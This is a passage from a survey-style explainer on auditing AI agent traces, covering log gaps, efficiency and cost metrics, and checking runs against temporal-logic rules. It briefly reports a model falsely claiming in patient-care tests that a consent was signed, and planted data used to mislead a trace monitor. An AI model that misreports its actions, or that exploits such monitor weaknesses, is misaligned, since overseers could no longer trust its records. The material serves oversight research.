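Dependency coverage would measure what share of the real influences between steps the log captures. In the refund run, the agent may have chosen $80 because of the order it opened in step 3 or because the customer mentioned that amount. To find out, a researcher could change the order total, replay the run and see whether the refund changes. The researcher would need a separate replay for each suspected influence.

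Temporal consistency would count contradictions in the log, such as an agent using a document after someone had withdrawn it. It is the easiest of the four because the analyst needs only the log. Provenance accuracy would measure whether the recorded links between steps are correct. Careful annotators can disagree about this, for example about whether the second look at the order helped cause the refund or was redundant. The survey therefore recommends publishing how far annotators agreed alongside any accuracy score.

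A log could score high on all four and still be inadequate for a particular question. Wang and colleagues argue that the evidence needed depends on the purpose of the analysis, and suggest removing one type of record at a time to find the smallest sufficient set. The banking experiment is an early example of this approach. Its result applies to payment fraud, and a study of wasted steps would probably need a different set of fields.

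### Weak, missing and altered records

An agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes records produced by the surrounding software, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and the agent's own statements. If the support agent writes "I have verified your identity", the message shows only that it wrote those words. The identity tool's log entry is much better evidence of whether it did. In the patient-care tests, an auditor who relied on Claude Opus 5's messages would have believed its false claim about a signed consent.

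The same caution applies to an agent's written reasoning, which is generated text and may cite a document the agent did not use or omit one that it did. A tool's record can mislead too. A payment service may report a refund as successful before the money moves, so the later state of the account is the stronger check.

Logs can also have gaps. By default, if the receiving system is unreachable, Anthropic's Agent SDK discards the records without warning and the agent carries on. The software sends traces in batches, normally every five seconds, and loses any unsent traces if something kills the process. Failed model requests may also lack token counts. These gaps can affect crashed and failed runs, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to see, and could make a system look cheaper and more reliable than it is.

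If an identity check is missing from such a log, the identity service's own log can show whether it happened. Wang and colleagues describe tools that observe an agent from outside, for example at the operating system or at the gateway between the agent and its tools. These can catch activity that the agent's own software fails to log, but they usually have less information about which task the activity belonged to, and few tools combine outside observation with the agent's own logging.

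People with access to a log may also change it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no reports of tamper-evident logs among the tracing systems it reviewed. A common method elsewhere is to store a short code with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous code. If someone later edits or deletes an old entry, the codes no longer match. The operator could still recompute all the codes, so an outside party needs to hold a copy of the latest one. Developers debugging their own agent don't need this protection, but it becomes important when a customer or regulator has to trust a company's log.

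An unaltered log may still contain false information. In the banking and workspace tests, Kekatos and colleagues showed that outsiders could mislead the monitor by planting text that looked like trusted account data. When the monitor accepted only data returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the attacks the researchers tried failed, and false alarms did not increase.

### Personal data and legal duties

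A complete log of a support agent also records detailed information about its customers, which may include names, addresses, complaints and passwords typed by mistake. By default, Anthropic's Agent SDK export includes tool names and durations but leaves out the content that the agent reads and writes. This would be enough to show that the agent issued a refund before checking the customer's identity, but not how much it refunded or what it told the customer.

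Other products offer fuller records. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes how organizations that use Claude in Excel, Word and other Office programs can export prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. The data goes to a system the customer runs, so the customer decides how long to keep it and how to encrypt it.

Leaving content out of a log limits what a checker can find. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records, and flagged only 71 of the 301 unsafe ones. In most of the unsafe cases, the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information, and rules about the type and order of actions can't detect that.

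Companies can expose less personal data and still keep some of the evidence. For example, a log can record that a customer passed an identity check, and when, without recording the date of birth they supplied. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends collecting less data, restricting access to it and limiting how long it is kept. It also points out that removing personal data can conflict with tamper protection, because an auditor may need what was removed to verify the log. One possible compromise is to protect the order and structure of the entries separately from their content.

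The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that handles shop refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their name on them, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period.

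The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Companies need to check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

For most systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for and lets the provider choose the fields. But logs for remote biometric identification must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

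## How is the efficiency of a path measured?

The simplest measures of efficiency count what a run used. Most of these counts come straight from the trace, but each leaves something out.

| Count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Steps | The size of each step: a quick lookup counts the same as an hour of testing |
| Tool calls | The text the model wrote and reread between calls |
| Tokens | The price, which differs for new input, reread input and output |
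| Time | The cause of a delay: the agent, a slow tool or an absent user |
| Money | The reason for a change: a price cut lowers the bill without improving the path |
| User turns | Whether the agent asked a needless question or a required one |

Logs from real use show that a single count can be misleading. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,265 coding sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At list prices, a session cost $9.70 on average, but the median was $0.61 because a few very long sessions pulled the average up. The 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the total time spent on tools.

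About 60% of the cost came from rereading earlier parts of the session. Providers keep this text in a temporary store, or cache, and charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. If the user pauses for too long, the cache expires and the model has to process the old text again, so two identical paths can differ in cost. In the larger collection of these logs that SyFI's *TraceLab* website covers, only 16% of the input processed outside the cache was new content.

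*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) calculates cost in three ways: the actual bill, the bill without the caching discount, and the tokens used, priced at the same rate for every model. An analyst judging the path would look at all three, since the actual bill also reflects the provider's pricing.

### Comparing a path with a reference

The path-length ratio is the number of steps in the reference path divided by the number in the actual path. The refund run from the first section took eight steps and its reference path has six, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

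The score would be the same if the agent had verified the customer's identity before paying, because the ratio doesn't depend on the order of steps. If the agent had skipped the identity check, the run would have seven steps and its score would rise to 0.86. An agent that avoided the two wasted lookups and also skipped the check would score 6/5, or 1.2. The ratio is therefore only useful for comparing runs that have already passed a compliance check.

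Some commercial tools combine several counts into one score. Future AGI's *step efficiency* metric, for example, gives a default weight of 40% to the expected number of steps and 30% each to duplicate calls and failed calls. A duplicate call can lower this score twice, once as a duplicate and once as an extra step. Users can change the weights, so scores from two companies may not be comparable.

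### Measuring efficiency without a reference path

Writing a reference path for every task is expensive. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose a method called TRACE that doesn't need one. It works in four steps:

1. After each tool call, the software adds the tool, its input and its result to a list called the evidence bank.
2. Once the agent has given a correct final answer, an LLM judge reads the answer and the evidence bank.
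3. The judge selects the smallest set of entries from which the answer follows.
4. The efficiency score is the number of selected entries divided by the number in the whole bank.

The refund run made seven tool calls. A judge that discards the wrong order and the repeated lookup keeps five entries, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. But the agent's final message, that the refund is on its way, follows equally well without the identity check. A judge that applies the definition literally would discard the check too, for a score of 4/7, or 0.57. TRACE suits questions that the agent has to answer from evidence, but it is a poor fit for tasks in which the agent changes something and has to follow rules.

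Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on two sets of 761 and 735 runs, which they made by having a language model insert flaws, such as irrelevant tool calls, into known good paths from two benchmarks. On the larger set, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94.6% of steps correctly with the evidence bank, compared with 86.1% when it read the whole trace without one. The evidence bank raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 55.7% to 70.5%. On the smaller set, the judge had to give the exact number of inefficient steps, and the evidence bank made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.

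The 94.6% is less impressive than it looks because only 171 of the 761 runs contained an inserted inefficiency, so a judge that rarely flagged anything would probably also do well. The instructions for inserting flaws also included repeating a call to "double-check" a result, so this kind of caution counts as waste by definition.

Kim and colleagues then used TRACE to score nine models on one of the benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-7B had similar accuracy (37% and 39%), but their average efficiency scores were 0.78 and 0.90. The choice of judge made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the successful Llama runs at 0.88, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored them at 0.71.

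TRACE normally scores only successful runs. When Kim and colleagues also applied it to failed runs, most models were less efficient in those. The exception was Mistral-7B, which scored 0.95 for efficiency despite answering no questions correctly. It tended to stop early, so it had little opportunity to take unnecessary steps.

### Repeated calls, loops and dead ends

Exact repeats are the easiest kind of waste to detect. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call with the same arguments and result as an earlier call in the run. Software can find these by comparing log entries, without an LLM judge. If the result has changed, the call doesn't count as a loop, because the agent has learned something new. The definition still produces some false alarms. An agent that checks a refund three times and gets "pending" each time is looping by this rule, even if waiting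 was the right thing to do.

On CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks with many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs, and in 57% when the software summarized older parts of the conversation to save space. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the agent's latest call, and the agent repeated that call 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was kept. A company that finds many loops in its traces should therefore check what its software removes from the agent's memory before blaming the model.

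Runs with loops fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, since a hard task could cause both. Training provides better evidence that the loops were wasteful. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, its average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while its success rate stayed at about 25%.

An exact comparison misses different calls that return the same information. *TraceLite* (2026), which examined coding runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, describes two different tool operations that returned an identical list of code changes. About 42% of tool results in its benchmark runs shared text with another result in the same run. *Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering* compares calls by meaning and skips those that are close to an earlier one. This catches a slightly reworded search,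 but it could also treat lookups of two different orders as repeats because their numbers are similar.

Dead ends are harder to find because the agent doesn't repeat anything. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one step from a run, replays the rest, and labels the step redundant if the task still succeeds. In one simulated household task, an agent had to find a knife, clean it and put it on a side table. It searched two drawers before finding the knife elsewhere, and the method labeled all four drawer steps redundant. Those steps were unnecessary in hindsight, but the agent didn't know where the knife was when it took them. The method also needs an environment that can be reset, so a company can't use it on a live system that pays real refunds.

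In *Redundant or Necessary?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find redundant steps just by reading a trace. They collected 200 successful tau2-bench runs, added artificial redundant steps, and had six experts label every step, which took about an hour per run. The labels covered repeats, dead ends, irrelevant calls, and calls that failed because of problems such as network errors.

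The best combination of model and method had an F1 score of only 24.9% at finding individual redundant steps. F1 penalizes both missed steps and false alarms, so a judge can't score well by rarely flagging anything. That is probably one reason the score is so far below TRACE's 94.6%. The runs were also long, at up to 110 steps. Showing GPT-4o the benchmark's list of correct actions raised its score on whole airline runs from 12.5% to only 24.4%. For now, an LLM judge's list of wasted steps is at best a guide to what a person should check.

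Methods that judge steps by hindsight also undervalue checks. Suppose that looking up an order a second time costs one cent, and that one lookup in 500 finds that the order has changed. The company then spends $5 on lookups for each wrong $80 refund it avoids, but in 499 of 500 traces the second lookup will appear to have achieved nothing. To decide whether a repeated call is worthwhile, an analyst needs to know how often it finds something across many runs and how much the mistake would cost. A second lookup is much easier to justify just before an irreversible payment than after it.

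### How much do agents waste?

The most detailed recent estimate is that about 18% of the tokens agents write are waste. It comes from Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, who tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on benchmarks of coding, customer service and general tool use. An LLM judge marked four kinds of removable text:

- restating information the agent already had
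- fetching the same unchanged information again
- padding, such as needless introductions
- detours, which looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary

Zeng and colleagues call the first three kinds strict waste. To check the judge, they deleted text it had marked and let the agent continue, using Kimi-K3, the only one of the six models whose full reasoning is visible. In coding tasks, deleting 41% of the reasoning as the agent worked left the success rate almost unchanged (89.0% before and 89.5% after). In general tool use, deleting 46% lowered it from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% in coding and 56.0% in general tool use.

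These tests support the judge's decisions about strict waste, but they didn't cover detours, which made up most of the waste for almost every model. The 18% is therefore an estimate of what was unnecessary in hindsight, and an agent could not have avoided all of it.

Cutting 18% of the output would directly save only about 2% of the cost in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, because output accounted for just 11% of that cost. The total saving would be somewhat larger, since agents reread their earlier output at later steps.

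Some of the waste came from the software around the model. Several coding tools started tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to errors and repeated attempts in many runs. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents wrote much more as they kept trying to install missing software, but the measured share of waste went down. The judge rated each attempt as reasonable, even though the task had become practically impossible. A very long run can therefore have a low measured share of waste.

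Other researchers define waste by the result. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) counts the entire cost of a failed payment task as wasted, and 20% of the cost of a research answer that scores 80 out of 100. This measure reflects what the customer received for the money, but it doesn't help a developer find which steps to remove.

Higher spending doesn't reliably improve results. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks. On average, the most expensive run of a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents also went back to view and edit the same files more often.

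### Cost per success and per completed task

Cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failed runs. Suppose agent A costs $0.40 a run and succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, while agent B costs $0.20 a run and succeeds in 50 of 100. The cost per success is then $0.50 for A and $0.40 for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 runs | $40 | $20 |
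| Successes | 80 | 50 |
| Cost per success | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Cost of repairing failures at $5 each | $100 | $250 |
| Total cost | $140 | $270 |
| Cost per completed task | $1.40 | $2.70 |

Agent B is cheaper per success, but agent A is much cheaper when a person has to repair every failure. The cost per completed task is then the cost of a run plus the failure rate times the cost of a repair. The two agents cost the same when a repair costs about $0.67, and few companies can get a person to repair a failure for that little.

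*Efficient Agents* (2025) uses cost per success as the expected cost of getting a correct solution. This assumes that someone can recognize a failure and try again, that each attempt has the same chance of success, and that failures do no harm. The second assumption does not hold for a task that an agent can never do, and the third does not hold for a failure such as a wrong refund.

The average must include failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones. If agent A's successes cost $0.30 each and its failures $0.80, its average is still $0.40. Counting only successful runs would give $0.30 per success instead of $0.50. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) adds the cost of one success to the cost of the failures expected before it. In its tests, most failed runs continued until they used up their token budget.

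Published benchmark results show the same trade-off. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of 75 health tasks for $136.15, or $3.58 per success. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $353.89, or $8.23 per success. The five additional successes cost about $44 each, so Opus is the better choice only if repairing a failure costs more than that.

Cost rankings can also change when users need an agent to succeed every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at $0.127. When the paper instead divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second.

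### Comparing runs in production

Most production requests have no reference path, so analysts can compare similar tasks with each other or compare a run with past successful runs. Both methods have biases.

Suppose one agent takes 6 steps for a simple refund and 12 for a disputed one, while another takes 7 and 13. The first is more efficient at both. But if 80% of its cases are disputed, compared with 20% of the other agent's, it will average 10.8 steps against 8.2 and look less efficient. Comparing the agents separately on simple and disputed refunds removes this error.

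Analysts have to group runs by information available before the run. If they group runs by the number of records the agent opened, a run that opened too many will be compared with other wasteful runs and look normal. Even sensible groups will contain a mix of easy and hard tasks. In the coding tests by Bai and colleagues, experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the wording of a request also matters in coding tasks, so a team that writes clearer instructions may appear to have a better agent.

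Past successful runs provide a realistic standard, such as the median number of steps for a simple refund. But easy requests are more likely to succeed, so the standard will be too strict for hard ones. It will also include any unnecessary steps common to the past runs, such as opening each order twice.

Using the shortest past run as the standard is even riskier. That run may have been short because the customer gave every detail in the first message, or because the agent skipped the identity check. Before setting the standard, analysts should remove runs that broke a rule and have some evidence that the remaining runs succeeded.

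A company comparing two agents can avoid much of this bias by assigning incoming requests to them at random, so that both receive a similar mix of easy and hard cases. It still needs many runs, because the cost of the same task can easily double from one attempt to the next, and a few very long sessions can dominate the average.

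## How can a trace be checked against rules?

A program can check a trace against a rule if everything the rule mentions appears in the log in a form the program can compare. The check may require one log entry or many. The table shows five kinds of rule for a refund agent.

| What the check needs | Example rule | How a program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| One call's arguments | No refund may exceed $100 | Read the amount in the refund call |
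| The order of calls | No refund until identity is verified | Remember which calls have already happened |
| Data linking calls | The verified customer must own the refunded order | Compare the customer's ID with the order's owner |
| Elapsed time | An identity check is valid for 15 minutes | Subtract one timestamp from another |
| The meaning of text | The agent must not promise what the policy forbids | A person or a language model has to interpret the message |

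Most rules in benchmarks are simple. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 requirements for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and that only five of the 93 needed methods that track the order of calls or the flow of data. Language models drafted the 57 medical requirements, so the proportions may differ for rules that companies write themselves.

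*ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules through the operating system, reports that many agent policies do concern the order of events or the flow of data. The disagreement may partly reflect what data each system stores. If the company's database marks a customer as verified, a program can enforce the identity rule by reading that field when the agent requests a refund. Without that field, the program has to search the agent's earlier calls for an identity check.

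A few rules can also account for many violations. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs. In tau2-bench tests with five Qwen models, the program stopped 1,702 calls. In 572 of these, the agent lacked authority, usually because the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the order. The program stopped 411 calls because they came too early, mostly before the agent had verified the customer or looked up the record. Some calls had both faults, and 164 of the early calls broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

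Rules about the sequence of calls often also need to check how the data in those calls is linked. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule for a shop's agent that must identify a customer before opening an order. The rule requires that the earlier lookup found someone, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that person. If the rule covered only the sequence of calls, an agent could identify one customer and then open another's order.

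The evidence on all these methods comes from tests, not from deployment.

### The refund rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must be true over a sequence of events. In this notation, "no refund until identity is verified" becomes:

(not refund) W verify

The W stands for "weak until", which means "until, if ever". The agent must not issue a refund until it verifies the customer, and if it never does, it must never issue one. A monitor can check the refund run against the rule one step at a time.

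| Step | Event | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer | Undecided |
| 2 to 4 | Open orders | Undecided |
| 5 | Issue the refund | Violated |
| 6 | Verify identity | Still violated |
| 7 and 8 | Check the status, tell the customer | Still violated |

The verdict at step 5 is final, so a monitor that checked calls before they ran could have blocked the refund at that point.

However, once the agent has verified one customer, it could pay refunds to anyone without breaking the rule. An analyst can fix this by applying the rule to each customer separately, so that it forbids a refund to any customer the agent has not yet verified.

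Sankar and colleagues write their rules in terms of past events. At each refund, the program looks for an earlier successful identity check. It can limit the search to events about the same customer or order, and to a time window such as the last 15 minutes. It can also check whether a condition has held continuously since an earlier event, such as whether an order has stayed unchanged since the customer approved the refund.

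### Comparing a whole path with a process model

A temporal rule checks whether a trace meets one requirement. Alignment, a conformance checking technique, compares the whole path with a process model and measures how far they differ. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as the state of the art in conformance checking.

The software searches the paths the model allows for the one closest to the trace, then lines the two up. Each event either matches, appears only in the trace (an extra event) or appears only in the model's path (a missing event). In the simplest version, each extra or missing event adds 1 to the distance between them. The table aligns the refund run with its six-step reference path, ignoring arguments such as order numbers.

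| Trace | Reference path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customer | Look up customer | Match |
| | Verify identity | Missing |
| Open order | Open order | Match |
| Open order | | Extra |
| Open order | | Extra |
| Issue refund | Issue refund | Match |
| Verify identity | | Extra |
| Check status | Check status | Match |
| Tell customer | Tell customer | Match |

Three extra events and one missing event give a cost of 4. In the worst case, nothing matches and the cost is 14, from the 8 events in the trace plus the 6 in the reference path. Fitness is 1 minus the cost divided by the worst-case cost, so here it is 1 - 4/14, or 0.71.

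This score penalizes the late identity check and the two needless lookups equally. The check gets a penalty of 2 because it is missing from the right place and extra in the wrong one, and each lookup gets a penalty of 1. Some variations on the reference path show the problem more clearly.

| Run | Cost | Worst case | Fitness | Obeys the identity rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order twice | 1 | 13 | 0.92 | Yes |
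| Never verifies identity | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | No |
| Verifies identity after opening the order but before the refund | 2 | 12 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Verifies identity just after the refund | 2 | 12 | 0.83 | No |

A better process model would let the agent verify identity before or after opening the order. The third run would then score 1, while the fourth would still score 0.83.

Analysts can also set higher penalties for some events, but this can raise the fitness of a run that checks identity too late. Suppose an extra or missing identity check carries a penalty of 10. For the original refund run, the alignment with the lowest total penalty matches the late check with the required one and treats the order lookups and the refund as misplaced. The total is only 6 out of a new worst case of 32, so fitness rises from 0.71 to 0.81. If a misplaced refund also carries a penalty of 10, fitness falls to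 0.56. Alignment is useful for finding where paths diverge, but a rule that an agent must never break needs its own pass or fail check.

### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez designed their rule language, AgentLTL, to measure compliance, enforce it and train models to comply better. For each tool call, their software records the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the call's position in the run. It would record step 5 of the refund run as the tool "issue refund", the arguments order 2209 and $80, the result "accepted" and position 4, since counting starts at zero. The record has no clock time, so a rule can limit the number of steps between two calls but not the number of minutes.

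Rules are built from three kinds of parts. Basic statements describe calls, for example that the agent called a tool with certain arguments or called one tool before another. Temporal operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" connect these statements. Quantifiers apply a rule to every item of a kind, as in "the agent later closes every file it opens". Rule writers can also add their own functions for special checks.

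Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the satisfied rules' share of the total weight. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, a rule about the full sequence of calls has a weight of 4 and a rule about exact arguments has a weight of 1. They gave arguments a low weight because one arithmetic error can make every later argument wrong. As with alignment, a run can score high despite a serious violation if it satisfies many other rules.

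The software can enforce a rule during a run only if some event in the run would prove that the agent has broken it. The identity rule meets this condition. A rule that the agent must eventually tell the customer about the refund does not, because the agent could still comply until the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, such as processing every item in a list. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the models could not guess the procedure from the names. A program generated each task and its correct sequence of 2 to 50 calls, then derived the rules from that sequence. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings:

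- No enforcement: the software only scores the finished run.
- Block and warn: the software blocks a call that breaks a rule, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- Soft block: the software blocks the call, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers, no enforcement | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block and warn | Compliance, soft block |
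|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 33% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Block and warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average. Soft block often did worse because it ended runs before the agent could correct itself.

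Every model had the most difficulty with the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. Some of these failures may be harmless. In one workflow, the agent applies one tool to even numbers and another to odd numbers, then adds up the results. An agent that handles all the even numbers first would get the same total but could still break the sequence rule.

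In the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The other half rewarded correct answers and closeness to the correct sequence, so the results don't show what the compliance score would achieve alone. On two workflows left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The trained model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

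They also tested a rule that every file path, identifier and number in an answer about code must appear in some tool result. With an ordinary prompt, two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers passed. When a stricter prompt told the models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, more answers passed, but most of the larger models' additional passes were refusals. A refusal passes automatically if it contains no file paths, identifiers or numbers to check.

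### Counting only successes that show their work

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) counts a success only if the trace contains evidence that the agent followed the procedure. The answer must be correct, and the agent must have called at least half of the tools the task required. Schabert and Peters call this grounded success.

The experiment used SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and vetting new business customers, with tools that return prepared responses. Four open-weight models received the same procedures in two ways. In one, the prompt contained the whole procedure and the agent decided how to proceed. In the other, a server gave the agent one step at a time and waited for it to report a result before giving the next. The experiment covered 15,475 runs in 13 domains. The table leaves out one domain whose many branches made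 the measure unreliable.

| Model | Runs using at least half the required tools, whole procedure → one step at a time | Grounded success, whole procedure → one step at a time | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | -2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | -2.9 points grounded, -4.7 overall |
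| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | -3.8 points |

Correct answers without enough evidence fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3%. The effect was much larger in vetting business customers. Given the whole procedure at once, Kimi K2.5 answered 71 of 90 tasks correctly, but in 34 of those it had called fewer than half the required tools. Given one step at a time, it answered only 54 correctly, all with enough evidence. Accuracy fell from 79% to 60%, while grounded success, which counts only correct answers with enough evidence, rose from 41% to 60%.

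The stepwise method reduces the agent's autonomy to make its path more predictable. When given the whole procedure at once, Ministral used an average of 20 different sequences of tools per domain. When DeepSeek received one step at a time instead, the share of its runs that followed its most common sequence rose from 65% to 78%, although Ministral improved much less. The stepwise method also prevents the agent from looking ahead. Average grounded success across the four models rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure, but fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos, which involves many branches. The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the agent reread the growing conversation at each step without a caching discount.

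The measure of evidence is lenient because it ignores the order of calls, their arguments and whether the agent used the results. The refund run called all five required tools, so it would count as a grounded success. An agent that skipped the identity check and called only the other four would also pass. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the stepwise method lowered adherence for GLM 5 from 87% to 84% and for Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs, so they could not establish a reliable stricter measure. The fall in unsupported answers also follows partly from the method's design, since the server withholds each step until the agent reports on the previous one.

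A trace can reveal errors in the test itself. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task because its barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 57% on that task when it had the whole procedure, partly because it read the barcode result from the task data instead of relying on the tool. It scored 45% when it followed the procedure one step at a time.

### Where the rules come from

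Analysts can take rules from a written policy, a known good run or the code of existing tools. AgentPex extracts them from the agent's prompt. Each source can be incomplete. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses the term "policy gap" for a difference between the written policy and what the organization requires. A checker that enforces the written policy perfectly will reproduce that gap. Safety and security benchmarks often contain few rules to extract. Of the 80 that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave agents no explicit safety rules and another 24% gave only general goals.

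More rules don't necessarily make a better checker. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to turn an 88-rule medical policy and constraints from existing software into code. Hong and colleagues had hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs on ordinary tasks, their rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to send data to the records system.

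Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the policy. But the benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so its tasks were not designed around these rules. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. Enforcing all the rules would have stopped nearly all this work. Mondl and colleagues also warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protections off.

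### Errors in translating policy into logic

A valid formula can still express the wrong rule. The table applies four versions of the refund rule to three runs: the original run, one in which the customer only asks a question, and one in which the agent pays even though the customer fails the identity check.

| Version of the rule | Original run | Question only | Failed check, then refund |
|---|---|---|---|
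| No refund until the customer passes the check, if ever | Violation | Pass | Violation |
| The same, but merely running the check is enough | Violation | Pass | Pass (missed) |
| No refund until the customer passes the check, which must happen | Violation | Violation (false alarm) | Violation |
| Every refund is eventually followed by a passed check | Pass (missed) | Pass | Violation |

Only the first version gives the right verdict on all three. A small set of example runs like these is an easy way to test a formula before using it on thousands of traces.

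People make such mistakes too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on temporal logic and found that participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas. The project began after a speaker at a robot planning talk made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed.

Published error rates for language models vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialized translator that produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 27.8%. It still did better than the much older general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 software requirements and concluded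 that such models are becoming useful assistants for this work, with people checking the results.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation success fell as formulas became more complex, while the length of the English text mattered less consistently. A short rule with several nested conditions may therefore need more careful review than a long but simple one.

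Translating each formal rule back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original wording can reveal errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on access rules with 650 planted errors, such as a wrong person, a wrong action or a permission turned into a prohibition. A language model found 94.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

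Another check is whether every requirement in the policy has at least one formal rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends this because a program can't enforce a condition that the formal policy omits. Sankar and colleagues proved that their software applies its rules correctly, but they point out that the proofs don't rule out mistakes in translating the policy into those rules.

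### Exceptions and vague rules

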